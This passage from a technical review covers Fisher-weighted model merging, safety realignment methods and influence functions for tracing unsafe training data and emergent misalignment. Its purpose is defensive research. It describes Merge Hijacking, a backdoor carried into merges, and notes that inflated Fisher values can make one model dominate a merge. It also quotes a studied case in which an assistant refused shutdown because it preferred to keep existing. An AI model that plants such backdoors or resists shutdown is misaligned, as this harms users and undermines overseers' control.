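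The experiments support low-rank sensitivity less strongly than the paper suggests. A matrix estimated from 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, whatever the data. The SafeAnchor result is more informative. Its 500 examples allowed up to 500 nonzero eigenvalues, yet eight directions captured 90% of the total, while random training data gave a nearly flat spectrum.

With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. They also suggest that curvature matters more for LoRA, so a score based on the starting Fisher matrix would miss much of the damage. This failure matters for AlignGuard-LoRA and SafeAnchor, which both rely on Fisher directions during LoRA fine-tuning. SafeAnchor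 may partly avoid the problem because it measures the Fisher information of the LoRA parameters and repeats the measurement after each subject, but the overlap experiments didn't test a score calculated that way.

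## Merging models with Fisher weights

EWC and gradient projection help only a developer who controls the fine-tuning. Merging works on finished models, so it can also repair a model that someone else has fine-tuned. A typical safety merge combines a task model that has lost some of its refusals with an aligned model that has kept them. Averaging their parameters may produce one model with both the task model's skill and the refusals. Fisher merging weights this average by each parameter's Fisher information in the two models.

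### Deriving the weighted average

Matena and Raffel start from the Laplace approximation described earlier, with the diagonal Fisher as the precision, and look for the parameters with the highest joint probability under all the models' Gaussians. For one parameter, with value θₘ and Fisher value Fₘ in model m, the log of that model's Gaussian is −½Fₘ(θ − θₘ)² plus a constant. Multiplying the Gaussians means adding their logs. With a mixing coefficient λₘ for each model, the quantity to maximise is

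−½ Σ λₘFₘ(θ − θₘ)².

Setting its slope to zero gives Σ λₘFₘ(θ − θₘ) = 0, and therefore

merged θ = Σ λₘFₘθₘ / Σ λₘFₘ.

Both sums run over the models, and the calculation is separate for each parameter. If all the Fisher values are equal, the formula becomes an ordinary average, so plain averaging assumes that every parameter matters equally in every model. Apart from its sign, the quantity above is a sum of EWC penalties, one for each model. Fisher merging is therefore less reliable, as EWC is, when parameters move far from their trained values.

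Suppose a parameter is 1 in the aligned model and 3 in the task model, with Fisher values of 9 and 1. The merged value is (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.2, close to the aligned model's value, while a plain average gives 2. If a different estimator for the task model produces Fisher values 100 times larger, the merged value becomes (9 × 1 + 100 × 3)/109 = 2.83, close to the task model's value, although neither model has changed. Using a batched estimate for one model and a per-example estimate for the other can cause a difference this large. Multiplying both models' Fisher values by 100 would change nothing, because only the ratio between them matters.

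### Carrying out a merge

1. Confirm that the models share an architecture and a starting model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. Two independently trained networks can therefore store the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from one starting point mostly keep the same order. A common ancestor isn't always enough, though. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, cite evidence that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat does serious damage, even though both descend from Llama-2.
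2. Choose the data for each Fisher estimate. Matena and Raffel used each model's own training data, with labels from the model. Engineers often can't do this for models they have downloaded, because the training data isn't public.
3. Put the estimates on the same scale. The safest way is to compute them all with the same code and then divide each model's values by their mean. This also removes any real difference in overall sensitivity between the models, which the mixing coefficients then have to restore.
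4. Set a floor for tiny values. If a parameter's Fisher values are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², the difference may be mostly numerical noise, but the formula still gives the first model 99% of the weight. When the values are close to zero in every model, Matena and Raffel use the parameter's value from a chosen "target model". They found that the choice of default made little difference in their experiments. For a safety merge, the aligned model is the sensible target, because low Fisher information can also mean that a model is very sure of its refusals.
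5. Choose the mixing coefficients on validation data. A search that scores only the new task will tend to favour the task model, so the validation data should include harmful prompts. The search may not correct a mistake in the third step. With 50 evenly spaced coefficients from 0 to 1, the most extreme ratio that still uses both models is 48 to 1, too small to undo a 100-fold error.
6. Measure the ASR, refusals of harmless requests and task performance separately. It also helps to read some of the merged model's answers, since *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging can make stretches of text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve.

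### The original experiments

Matena and Raffel tested the method mainly on BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers used to classify text. They first merged five BERT models that other people had fine-tuned on the same task. On all three tasks they tried, Fisher merging was more accurate than plain averaging, and about as accurate as running all five models and averaging their predictions, which takes five times as much computation.

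Another experiment tested whether merging could transfer skill between tasks. The target task was RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the donor model was trained on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind. Fisher merging reached 73.4% accuracy on RTE when the Fisher estimates used the full training sets, and 72.7% when they used only 256 examples. Both results beat plain averaging, but ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and then on RTE did better still.

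The advantage over plain averaging was often small. In an image-recognition test, Fisher merging added about one percentage point of accuracy on the original task at the setting that worked best on unfamiliar images. When they merged specialist text classifiers with models trained further on scientific papers, the results were mixed:

| Task | Unmerged | Plain average | Fisher merging |
|---|---|---|---|
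| Chemical–protein relations | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Purpose of citations | 70.5 | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 81.0 | 81.7 | 81.3 |

The scores are averages over five runs. On the citation task, the two merging methods had standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.7 points, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

A Fisher merge with RTE took about a sixth as much computation as fine-tuning, mostly to estimate the Fisher information, while a plain average took less than 1% as much. An engineer can reuse the estimate in later merges, which spreads that computation across them.

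### Later comparisons with simpler methods

Most newer methods work with task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model's parameters and those of its starting model. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a tuned scale, and adds the result to the starting model. TIES discards the small changes in each task vector, chooses a positive or negative sign for every parameter, and averages only the changes with that sign.

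He and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They made five specialists from each of eight starting models, one each for instruction following, mathematics, languages, coding and safety, and then merged the five. The table gives the merged models' performance in these subjects as a percentage of the specialists', and their performance on unrelated tests as a percentage of the starting model's. The last column gives the number of settings they tried on validation data. Localize-and-Stitch learns which small set of parameters each task needs and copies only those.

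| Method | Five subjects | Unrelated tests | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging | 83.0 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Plain average | 83.1 | 91.0 | 0 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 | 30 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 | 10 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7 | 87.8 | 0 |

Fisher merging came last in both columns of all the methods tested. But the large gap on unrelated tests comes entirely from two models, Gemma-2-9b and its instruction-tuned version. On the other six models, Fisher merging averaged 92.5 and plain averaging 92.6. For Fisher merging, He and colleagues also skipped the original method's search for mixing coefficients and gave every model equal weight, but they did run such a search for task arithmetic and TIES.

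He et al. suggest that the diagonal approximation may be too crude for large language models. Dilution may also contribute. If only one of five models changed a parameter, a plain average keeps a fifth of the change. Fisher merging keeps more only if the other four models are less sensitive to that parameter, but they may well be sensitive to it even though they didn't change it. Task arithmetic avoids this problem by tuning the overall scale of the changes.

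Other comparisons also tend to favour the simpler methods. On seven language-classification tasks in *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026), Fisher merging averages 58.7, TIES 64.8 and task arithmetic 69.7. Fisher merging beats the other two only on RTE, where all three do worse than the model before any fine-tuning. A second set of tests in the paper gives mixed results. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that task arithmetic improves steadily as the number of models grows, while TIES stays close to the starting model's performance.

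Fisher information may be more useful for deciding how strongly to merge each layer. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses it this way to merge a mathematics model with a reasoning model, each with 7 billion parameters. Adding the layer weights to TIES raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 81.8 to 90.2. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the score fell from 33.3 to 26.7, a difference of two problems. The paper tests reasoning but not refusals.

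Song and Zheng write that diagonal Fisher weights consistently beat plain averaging, but they cite only the original experiments. The *MergeBench* results don't support that claim for current language models.

### Merging to preserve refusals

*MergeBench* includes safety among its five subjects and measures it mainly by how often a model refuses harmful requests. But the scores it reports are averages over all five, so a merged model could refuse far fewer harmful requests and offset the drop with a higher mathematics score. Song and Zheng also write that Fisher merging gives priority to safety-critical weights. They again cite Matena and Raffel, who didn't test safety.

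Studies that do measure refusals after a merge mostly don't use Fisher weights. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merges each fine-tuned model with its aligned original, using plain interpolation and two variants, and measures the ASR. MagMax, which lowered the ASR in *Unforgotten Safety*, doesn't use Fisher weights either.

In *AlignMerge*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Fisher information to preserve alignment during merging. They warn that Fisher-weighted averaging, like plain averaging and task vectors, can keep the loss low while destroying alignment. Their method instead uses the Fisher matrix as a geometric constraint that keeps the merged model close to an already aligned one. The case for using ordinary Fisher merging to preserve refusals therefore rests on general merging results, which are weak.

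Merging can preserve a model's refusals while damaging finer safety skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. One learned to refuse adversarial prompts and refused 88.0% of them. The other learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and was right 77.0% of the time. The researchers then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods without Fisher information. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the adversarial prompts, but their grading accuracy was at most 12.9%, worse than guessing. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

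The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so training for the two skills hadn't moved the parameters in opposite directions. But the refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer, probably in part because the refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the amounts of data, plain averaging still gave only 10.5% grading accuracy. One method reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

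Fisher weights could in principle protect the smaller skill, although Choudhary and colleagues didn't test this. The weights measure how sensitive a model's output is to each parameter, regardless of how far the parameter has moved. Suppose the grading model changed a parameter by 1 and the refusal model left it alone. A plain average keeps half of this change. With Fisher values of 9 for the grading model and 1 for the refusal model, Fisher merging keeps 90% of it.

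### Which model's behaviour wins

In a Fisher merge, the data used for each estimate can matter as much as the models. Suppose a parameter is 1 in the aligned model and 0 in the task model. The task model's Fisher value for that parameter, measured on its own task, is 1. If the aligned model's Fisher value is 4 on harmful prompts, the merged parameter is 0.8. If the engineer measures the aligned model on ordinary conversations and gets 0.1, the merged parameter is 0.09, and the merge discards most of what the parameter contributed to refusals. Harmful prompts are therefore the natural choice for estimating the aligned model's Fisher values, perhaps with some ordinary text to protect its general abilities.

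But the right prompts don't solve the problem of confident refusals. Suppose "yes" in the earlier yes-or-no model means a refusal. The aligned model refuses with probability 0.999, so t is 6.9 and its Fisher value is 0.001. A second model now refuses with probability only 0.1, so t is −2.2 and its Fisher value is 0.09. The Fisher-weighted average of t is about −2.1, which gives a refusal probability of only 0.11, compared with 0.91 for the plain average of about 2.4. Fisher merging gives the unsafe model more weight here because its output is less certain, and so more sensitive to the parameter.

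The effect is probably weaker in a real network, and none of the studies above measured it. Still, the example is a reason to test a plain average alongside any Fisher merge and to check the aligned model's total weight in the layers that matter most for refusals.

Fisher information is also the same for a refusal as for an equally confident harmful answer. In the yes-or-no model, refusing with probability 0.9 and refusing with probability 0.1 both give a Fisher value of 0.09, so a merge of the two refuses half the time. The merged model can therefore inherit unsafe behaviour from a model that the engineer may not know is unsafe. Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging a misaligned model with aligned ones compromised the safety of the result.

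An attacker can also do this deliberately. Song and Zheng describe Merge Hijacking, an attack in which someone publishes a model designed to carry a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, into any merge that includes it. They also describe work in which averaging several models removed backdoors, so merging can either spread or dilute them. An attacker who also supplies the model's Fisher values could inflate them 100-fold to make that model dominate the merge, as in the example of 1 and 3. The person merging the models can prevent this inflation by computing and normalising every Fisher estimate themselves, but that does not prevent the backdoor itself.

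### Restoring only selected parameters

A merge can also be all or nothing for each parameter, taking the value from a safe model where the parameter seems safety-critical and leaving the task model's value everywhere else. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, use this approach to repair models after fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples. NLSR stands for neuron-level safety realignment. The method requires no further training of the damaged model and works on LoRA weights:

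1. Build a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. Starting from the weights W₀ of a model trained on example answers, and the weights Wₐ after training on human preferences, the method continues in the same direction: (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀. With β = 0.5, a weight that went from 1 to 2 during preference training becomes 2.5.
2. Run safety data through the reference model and find the main directions of each layer's outputs with a singular value decomposition. Project the weights onto these directions and mark the largest 20% as safety-critical.
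3. Compare the marked weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the reference model, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. Low similarity suggests that fine-tuning has damaged the layer.
4. In the damaged layers, replace the marked weights with the reference model's values. A random draw decides which layers this includes, and low similarity makes a layer more likely to be chosen.

The method computes its scores from the size of the projected weights, without gradients or Fisher information. Yi and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, of which between 1% and 30% were harmful. The table averages the results over five proportions of harmful data. A separate classifier labelled the answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

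| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, fine-tuned without a defence | 61.1 | 94.8 |
| SafeLoRA, which corrects whole layers | 53.1 | 94.0 |
| ConstrainedSFT, which acts during fine-tuning | 52.7 | 95.2 |
| NLSR | 22.8 | 95.1 |

On school mathematics problems with 5% harmful data, NLSR reduced unsafe answers from 53.2% to 15.4% and raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.6%. The size of the safety improvement depends on how the developer originally aligned the model. When that alignment used only example answers, without preference training, NLSR reduced unsafe answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety in the original model.

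It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights. The reference model was deliberately made safer than the aligned one, so copying any large part of it might help. Replacing a random 20% of the weights in the same layers would test this, but the main results don't include this comparison. Yi and colleagues also report that, after the first step, different scoring methods picked largely the same neurons. If this holds for Fisher scores too, using them in the second step would probably change little.

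*MergeBench* gives some general support for selecting parameters, since Localize-and-Stitch had the highest average score over the five subjects, 89.7. But a simpler version that keeps only the largest changes from each model scored 89.1, so the size of a change was almost as good a guide as learned importance, at least for this average.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera et al., 2025) selects whole layers instead. It uses cosine similarity to find layers that have moved away from safe behaviour, and merges only those layers with their counterparts in a safety-aligned model. When Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct were fine-tuned on mathematics or medical questions, this consistently reduced harmful outputs compared with the other defences, without much loss on the task. The best mixtures gave the safe model only 10% to 40% of the weight in the merged layers, so *SafeMERGE* needs much less of the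 safe model than NLSR's complete replacement.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticises earlier work on safety-aware merging for relying on fixed test prompts and a narrow range of models or skills. A harder test is an adaptive attack such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers it. The paper's repair method estimates which directions in parameter space erode refusals, using a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. It then removes those directions from the updates before merging. SafeAnchor does something similar to every gradient during training, but this method needs only the finished models and no Fisher matrix.

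## Tracing behaviour to training data with influence functions

Merging can repair a model, but it doesn't reveal what damaged it. A developer whose model becomes harmful after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples may want to find the examples responsible, remove them and train again. Testing each example by retraining without it would take 6,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all these runs from the gradients of the existing model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

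### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss L(θ). Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), where ℓ is the loss on that example. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L. If v is the gradient of the example's log-probability, which is −∇ℓ(z), then

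dθ/dε = H⁻¹v.

The last step turns this movement into a change in behaviour. Let u be the query gradient, the gradient of the log-probability of the response that the developer wants to explain. Multiplying the movement by u gives uᵀH⁻¹v. For language models, researchers replace H with the Fisher matrix on the training data plus a damping constant c:

influence score = uᵀ(F + cI)⁻¹v.

Under this sign convention, a positive score means extra weight on the example makes the response more likely. In a dataset of N examples, removing one is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so the log-probability of the response should change by about −score/N. Sign conventions differ between papers because some use the gradient of a loss for the query and some define the score as the effect of removal. A training example used as its own query should always get a positive score under the convention here, which gives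 a quick check of the sign.

The inverse Fisher gives sensitive directions less weight. Suppose both gradients are (1, 1) and F = diag(9, 1). Without damping the score is 1/9 + 1 = 1.11, and with damping of 1 it is 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6. The first parameter has nine times the Fisher information of the second but contributes only a tenth of the undamped score, because the existing data already constrain it tightly and one more example would hardly move it. EWC, by contrast, penalises movement of the first parameter nine times as heavily as movement of the second. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adds that the inverse favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

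Damping can change which training examples rank highest. With the same F and a query of (1, 1), training gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.33 and 1 without damping, so the second example ranks higher. A damping of 10 changes the scores to 0.16 and 0.09, so the first ranks higher. The order switches at a damping of 3. When the damping is much larger than every eigenvalue of F, the ranking is the same as for the plain dot product uᵀv.

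### What the score estimates

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where H is invertible. Training of large models usually stops before reaching a minimum, and there can be many equally good minima. *Steering by Influence* explains that the classical formula is undefined in these cases. Replacing H with the damped Fisher matrix makes the calculation possible but changes what the score means.

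Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the new meaning. The damped score is a linear approximation to something they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the finished parameters θ₀, whether or not training had converged, the PBRF finds the parameters that minimise

average D(new outputs, old outputs) + εℓ(z, θ) + (c/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

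D is the Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex loss at the new outputs and its straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. For a language model's cross-entropy loss, it equals the KL divergence from the old output probabilities to the new ones. For a small step d, the whole expression is approximately ½dᵀFd − εvᵀd + (c/2)dᵀd plus a constant. Its minimum is at d = ε(F + cI)⁻¹v, which is the parameter change on which the influence score is based. The first and last terms are a full-matrix EWC penalty and an L2 penalty, respectively. The score therefore describes the effect of training the finished model slightly more on one example while keeping it close to its current outputs and parameters.

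An influence score doesn't necessarily show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without the example. An example seen early in training may have set the model on a path that later examples reinforced, and a small step from the final parameters can't undo that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. The PBRF gives the score a precise meaning, and some newer work uses it as the standard of accuracy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the joint influence of several examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF rather than with the response to the reweighted training objective. But even estimates that match the PBRF perfectly might not predict the effect of removing the examples and retraining.

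### Carrying out a trace

1. Choose the query. It can be a single response, but then the trace may pick up its incidental wording. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate how aligned they were. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its rating and the average for that question. Features common to all the answers, such as being in English, then largely cancel.
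2. Fit EK-FAC to the training data, with labels sampled from the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, calculate that in feed-forward layers the stored factors take 5.25 times as much space as the weights.
3. Set the damping. Heo and colleagues use a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each weight matrix. For diag(9, 1) this gives 0.5 and a score of 0.77. It is worth repeating the trace at several values to see whether the top documents change.
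4. Shortlist the training documents. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as one full pass of training, so researchers first select documents that share rare words with the query or have similar embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). The shortlist will miss an influential document that looks unrelated to the query.
5. Score the shortlisted documents and read the highest-ranked ones.
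6. Retrain without the top documents and measure the behaviour again. For comparison, remove the same number at random and the same number from the bottom of the ranking, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

Retraining can test a whole ranking or only the top of it. The GPT-2 test described earlier covered the whole ranking with 100 models, each trained on a random half of the text. Heo and colleagues added up the scores in each half and measured how well the totals predicted the order of the models' losses on test passages. To test the top, they removed between 50 and 300 of the highest-scoring blocks of text and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the test passages, using five seeds. EK-FAC did better than a plain gradient dot product, so the Fisher matrix improved predictions of the effects of retraining in this experiment. Such tests are impractical on the pretraining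 data of a large model, but practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

### The first traces in large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first applied the method to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Earlier work had been limited to image models with up to 300 million parameters, because inverting the curvature took thousands of steps for each query. They used EK-FAC to scale the method to models with 52 billion parameters, and matched the accuracy of the older iterative method in a small fraction of the time.

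In one of their queries, an assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One, for example, discussed Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

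This is consistent with role-play, in which the larger model draws on stories about characters who don't want to die. It is weaker evidence about the fine-tuned assistant, because the influence scores came from pretrained models and can't measure what fine-tuning contributed. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the pretraining data and covered only the feed-forward layers. They tested their estimates against the PBRF, not against retraining, and expect the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

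Two of their other findings matter for safety work. Influence was spread over many passages, though a few scored much higher than the rest, which suggests that deleting a handful of documents would seldom remove a behaviour from a pretrained model. A passage's influence also fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, so a trace can miss a document that contains the right information in a different order.

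### Fine-tuned models and cheaper scores

Bao and colleagues extended the method to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus (α/2)‖θ − θ_pre‖², where θ_pre are the pretrained parameters. A pretraining document that shifts θ_pre then also shifts the final parameters. Leaving out a constant factor, the score is

uᵀ(F_fine + c₁I)⁻¹(F_pre + c₂I)⁻¹v,

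with u measured on the fine-tuned model and v on the pretrained one. Sensitive directions now lose weight twice. If both Fisher matrices are diag(9, 1) and both gradients are (1, 1), the undamped score is 1/81 + 1 = 1.01. The assumption that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters held reasonably well for two pairs of public models, in which the parameters had moved by at most 8% of their original length.

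Bao and colleagues compared approximations on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters. They used each approximation to rank 500 training examples for each of ten queries, then compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, a slower but more exact way to compute the inverse.

| Method | Rank correlation | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 seconds |
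| EK-FAC, feed-forward layers only | 0.52 | 1.1 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA, the older iterative method | 0.52 | None | 1.3 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |

EK-FAC gives the best ranking for the time it takes. But the comparison favours it over the dot product, because the reference ranking uses the same influence formula as EK-FAC. The comparison tests how well EK-FAC computes the influence score, but not how well that score predicts the results of retraining.

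In a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, the multi-stage score was also better than the ordinary one at finding the sentences that support a fact when damping was 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴, both were close to the gradient dot product, as expected from the earlier example for heavy damping. No method came near perfect retrieval. A high score also doesn't mean that a document supports the model's answer. In one trace, a model had answered that fortune cookies come from China, but the most influential Wikipedia article said that they are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from Kyoto.

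Both versions of the score still rely on the final parameters of each stage. TracIn, an older method, avoids this by comparing gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, without a Fisher matrix. SOURCE approximates the course of training, and Bao and colleagues cite results in which it beat influence functions on BERT and GPT-2. They couldn't compare their own method with SOURCE because the code for SOURCE wasn't available.

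Developers who want to run many queries on one model can compress and store gradients with Heo and colleagues' method, then reuse them. On GPT-2, the method predicted the effects of retraining nearly as well with 384 kilobytes per example as uncompressed K-FAC did with 162 megabytes. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 100 queries against 1,000 examples took about a minute on one processor, starting from partly compressed gradients. The matrices used for compression take up another 481 gigabytes regardless of the number of examples, so the method is best suited to very large datasets.

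### Finding unsafe training data

Influence scores could help a developer find harmful examples hidden in a fine-tuning dataset. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DATE-LM* by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned small models on the mixture and gave each method 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as queries. In a harder version, they also added harmful requests paired with proper refusals, which a filter should keep.

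The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01. LESS is a gradient-similarity method designed for choosing fine-tuning data, and WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise harmful text.

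| Method | Ordinary data | With refusals added | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | 0.609 | 0.334 | 12 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 1.25 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | 1.25 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 2.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | Not reported |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | Not reported |

EK-FAC did slightly better than the dot product but worse than gradient cosine similarity, which took about a tenth of the time. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence scores to penalise toxic training examples instead of deleting them, cites work with the opposite result, in which influence functions beat gradient and representation similarity.

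Gradient length may explain part of the difference. A training example with a gradient ten times as long gets ten times the influence score, even if its direction is no closer to the query's, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. Dividing each EK-FAC score by the lengths of the transformed gradients would remove this disadvantage, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test this.

Adding refusals barely affected WildGuard but hurt every method that compares gradients or hidden states, because a refusal shares its topic and much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer to the same request. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since deleting refusals from the training data could make the model less safe.

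The choice of query mattered even more. When Jiao and colleagues used unsafe answers written by the model itself as queries, instead of unsafe examples from the datasets, EK-FAC's score on one source fell from 1.000 to 0.007 with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason: most words in a long harmful answer are harmless, and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful ones.

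Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, among about 41,700 safe ones. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B to suggest unsafe training examples, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed ones as queries. They ranked the data by gradient cosine similarity to the queries, without a Fisher matrix. About half of the top 100 were unsafe (51% with Llama-3-8B and 52% with Gemma-2-9B), compared with 46% for WildGuard. In a second test, they hid 65 unsafe examples from XSTest-Response, a set of labelled answers to safe and unsafe prompts. Precision was 57% with Llama-3-8B and 53% with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 59% for WildGuard.

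They removed the 100 top-ranked training examples, retrained, and measured the attack success rate on held-out harmful prompts. The last row is for models trained only on ordinary conversations, without the unsafe examples or the refusals that came with them.

| Data removed | Llama, ToxicChat | Llama, XSTest | Gemma, ToxicChat | Gemma, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 50 | 90.0 | 100 |
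| Top 100 by Llama-Guard-3-8B | 90.0 | 50 | 90.0 | 30 |
| Top 100 by WildGuard | 90.0 | 15 | 80.0 | 20 |
| Top 100 by gradient similarity | 86.7 | 5 | 66.7 | 15 |
| All added data | 66.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 70 |

Gradient similarity gave the lowest ASR of the three filters in every column. But the tests used only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest, so the gap between 86.7% and 90% is one prompt. Gradient similarity also had an advantage over the classifiers because it used examples that people had checked.

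Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with LESS. Using the data without added refusals, they removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained three models. LESS gave a lower ASR than WildGuard in all nine comparisons, although WildGuard was better on average at identifying unsafe examples. With Llama-3.1-8B on ToxicChat, for example, the ASR fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and to 27.3% with WildGuard. One explanation is that gradient methods select the unsafe examples that affect the model most, while a classifier selects those that look worst. Chance may also play a part, because removing WildGuard's selections once raised the ASR from 74% to 80%. Jiao and colleagues didn't retrain with EK-FAC's selections, so neither study shows whether using the Fisher matrix would lower the ASR further.

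### Explaining emergent misalignment

All the examples in a dataset of bad advice are harmful, so a classifier has little to separate. Influence scores may still show which of them spread misalignment beyond the subject of the training data. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test questions. They removed a fifth of the data in different ways and trained 12 models for each:

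| Data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest EK-FAC influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest EK-FAC influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | About 45% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The scores carry information about the effects of training, even in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on successive tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower. But the filter was a weak safety measure, since a model trained without the worst fifth of the examples still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

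Some of the effect comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. Training on only the least influential fifth of the examples reduced the rate of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%, so the influential examples may partly be those that teach bad career advice most efficiently. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

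Gradient cosine similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC in these experiments and was much faster, so Paulo and colleagues used it to compare models. A model's own scores worked best. Scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but scores from different models often agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. A developer therefore can't rely on a trace from one model to clean the data for another, and even a trace from the right model depends somewhat on the run.

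Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that ordinary influence functions depend too much on the wording of a query. They cite work in which examples with large influence scores had almost no effect on the meaning of a language model's answers. In their own test, a model had answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. The ordinary influence function traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence keeps the inverse curvature matrix but replaces the query gradient with the gradient of the model's activation along an "evil" direction, like the persona vectors described earlier. This method traced the answer to data about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

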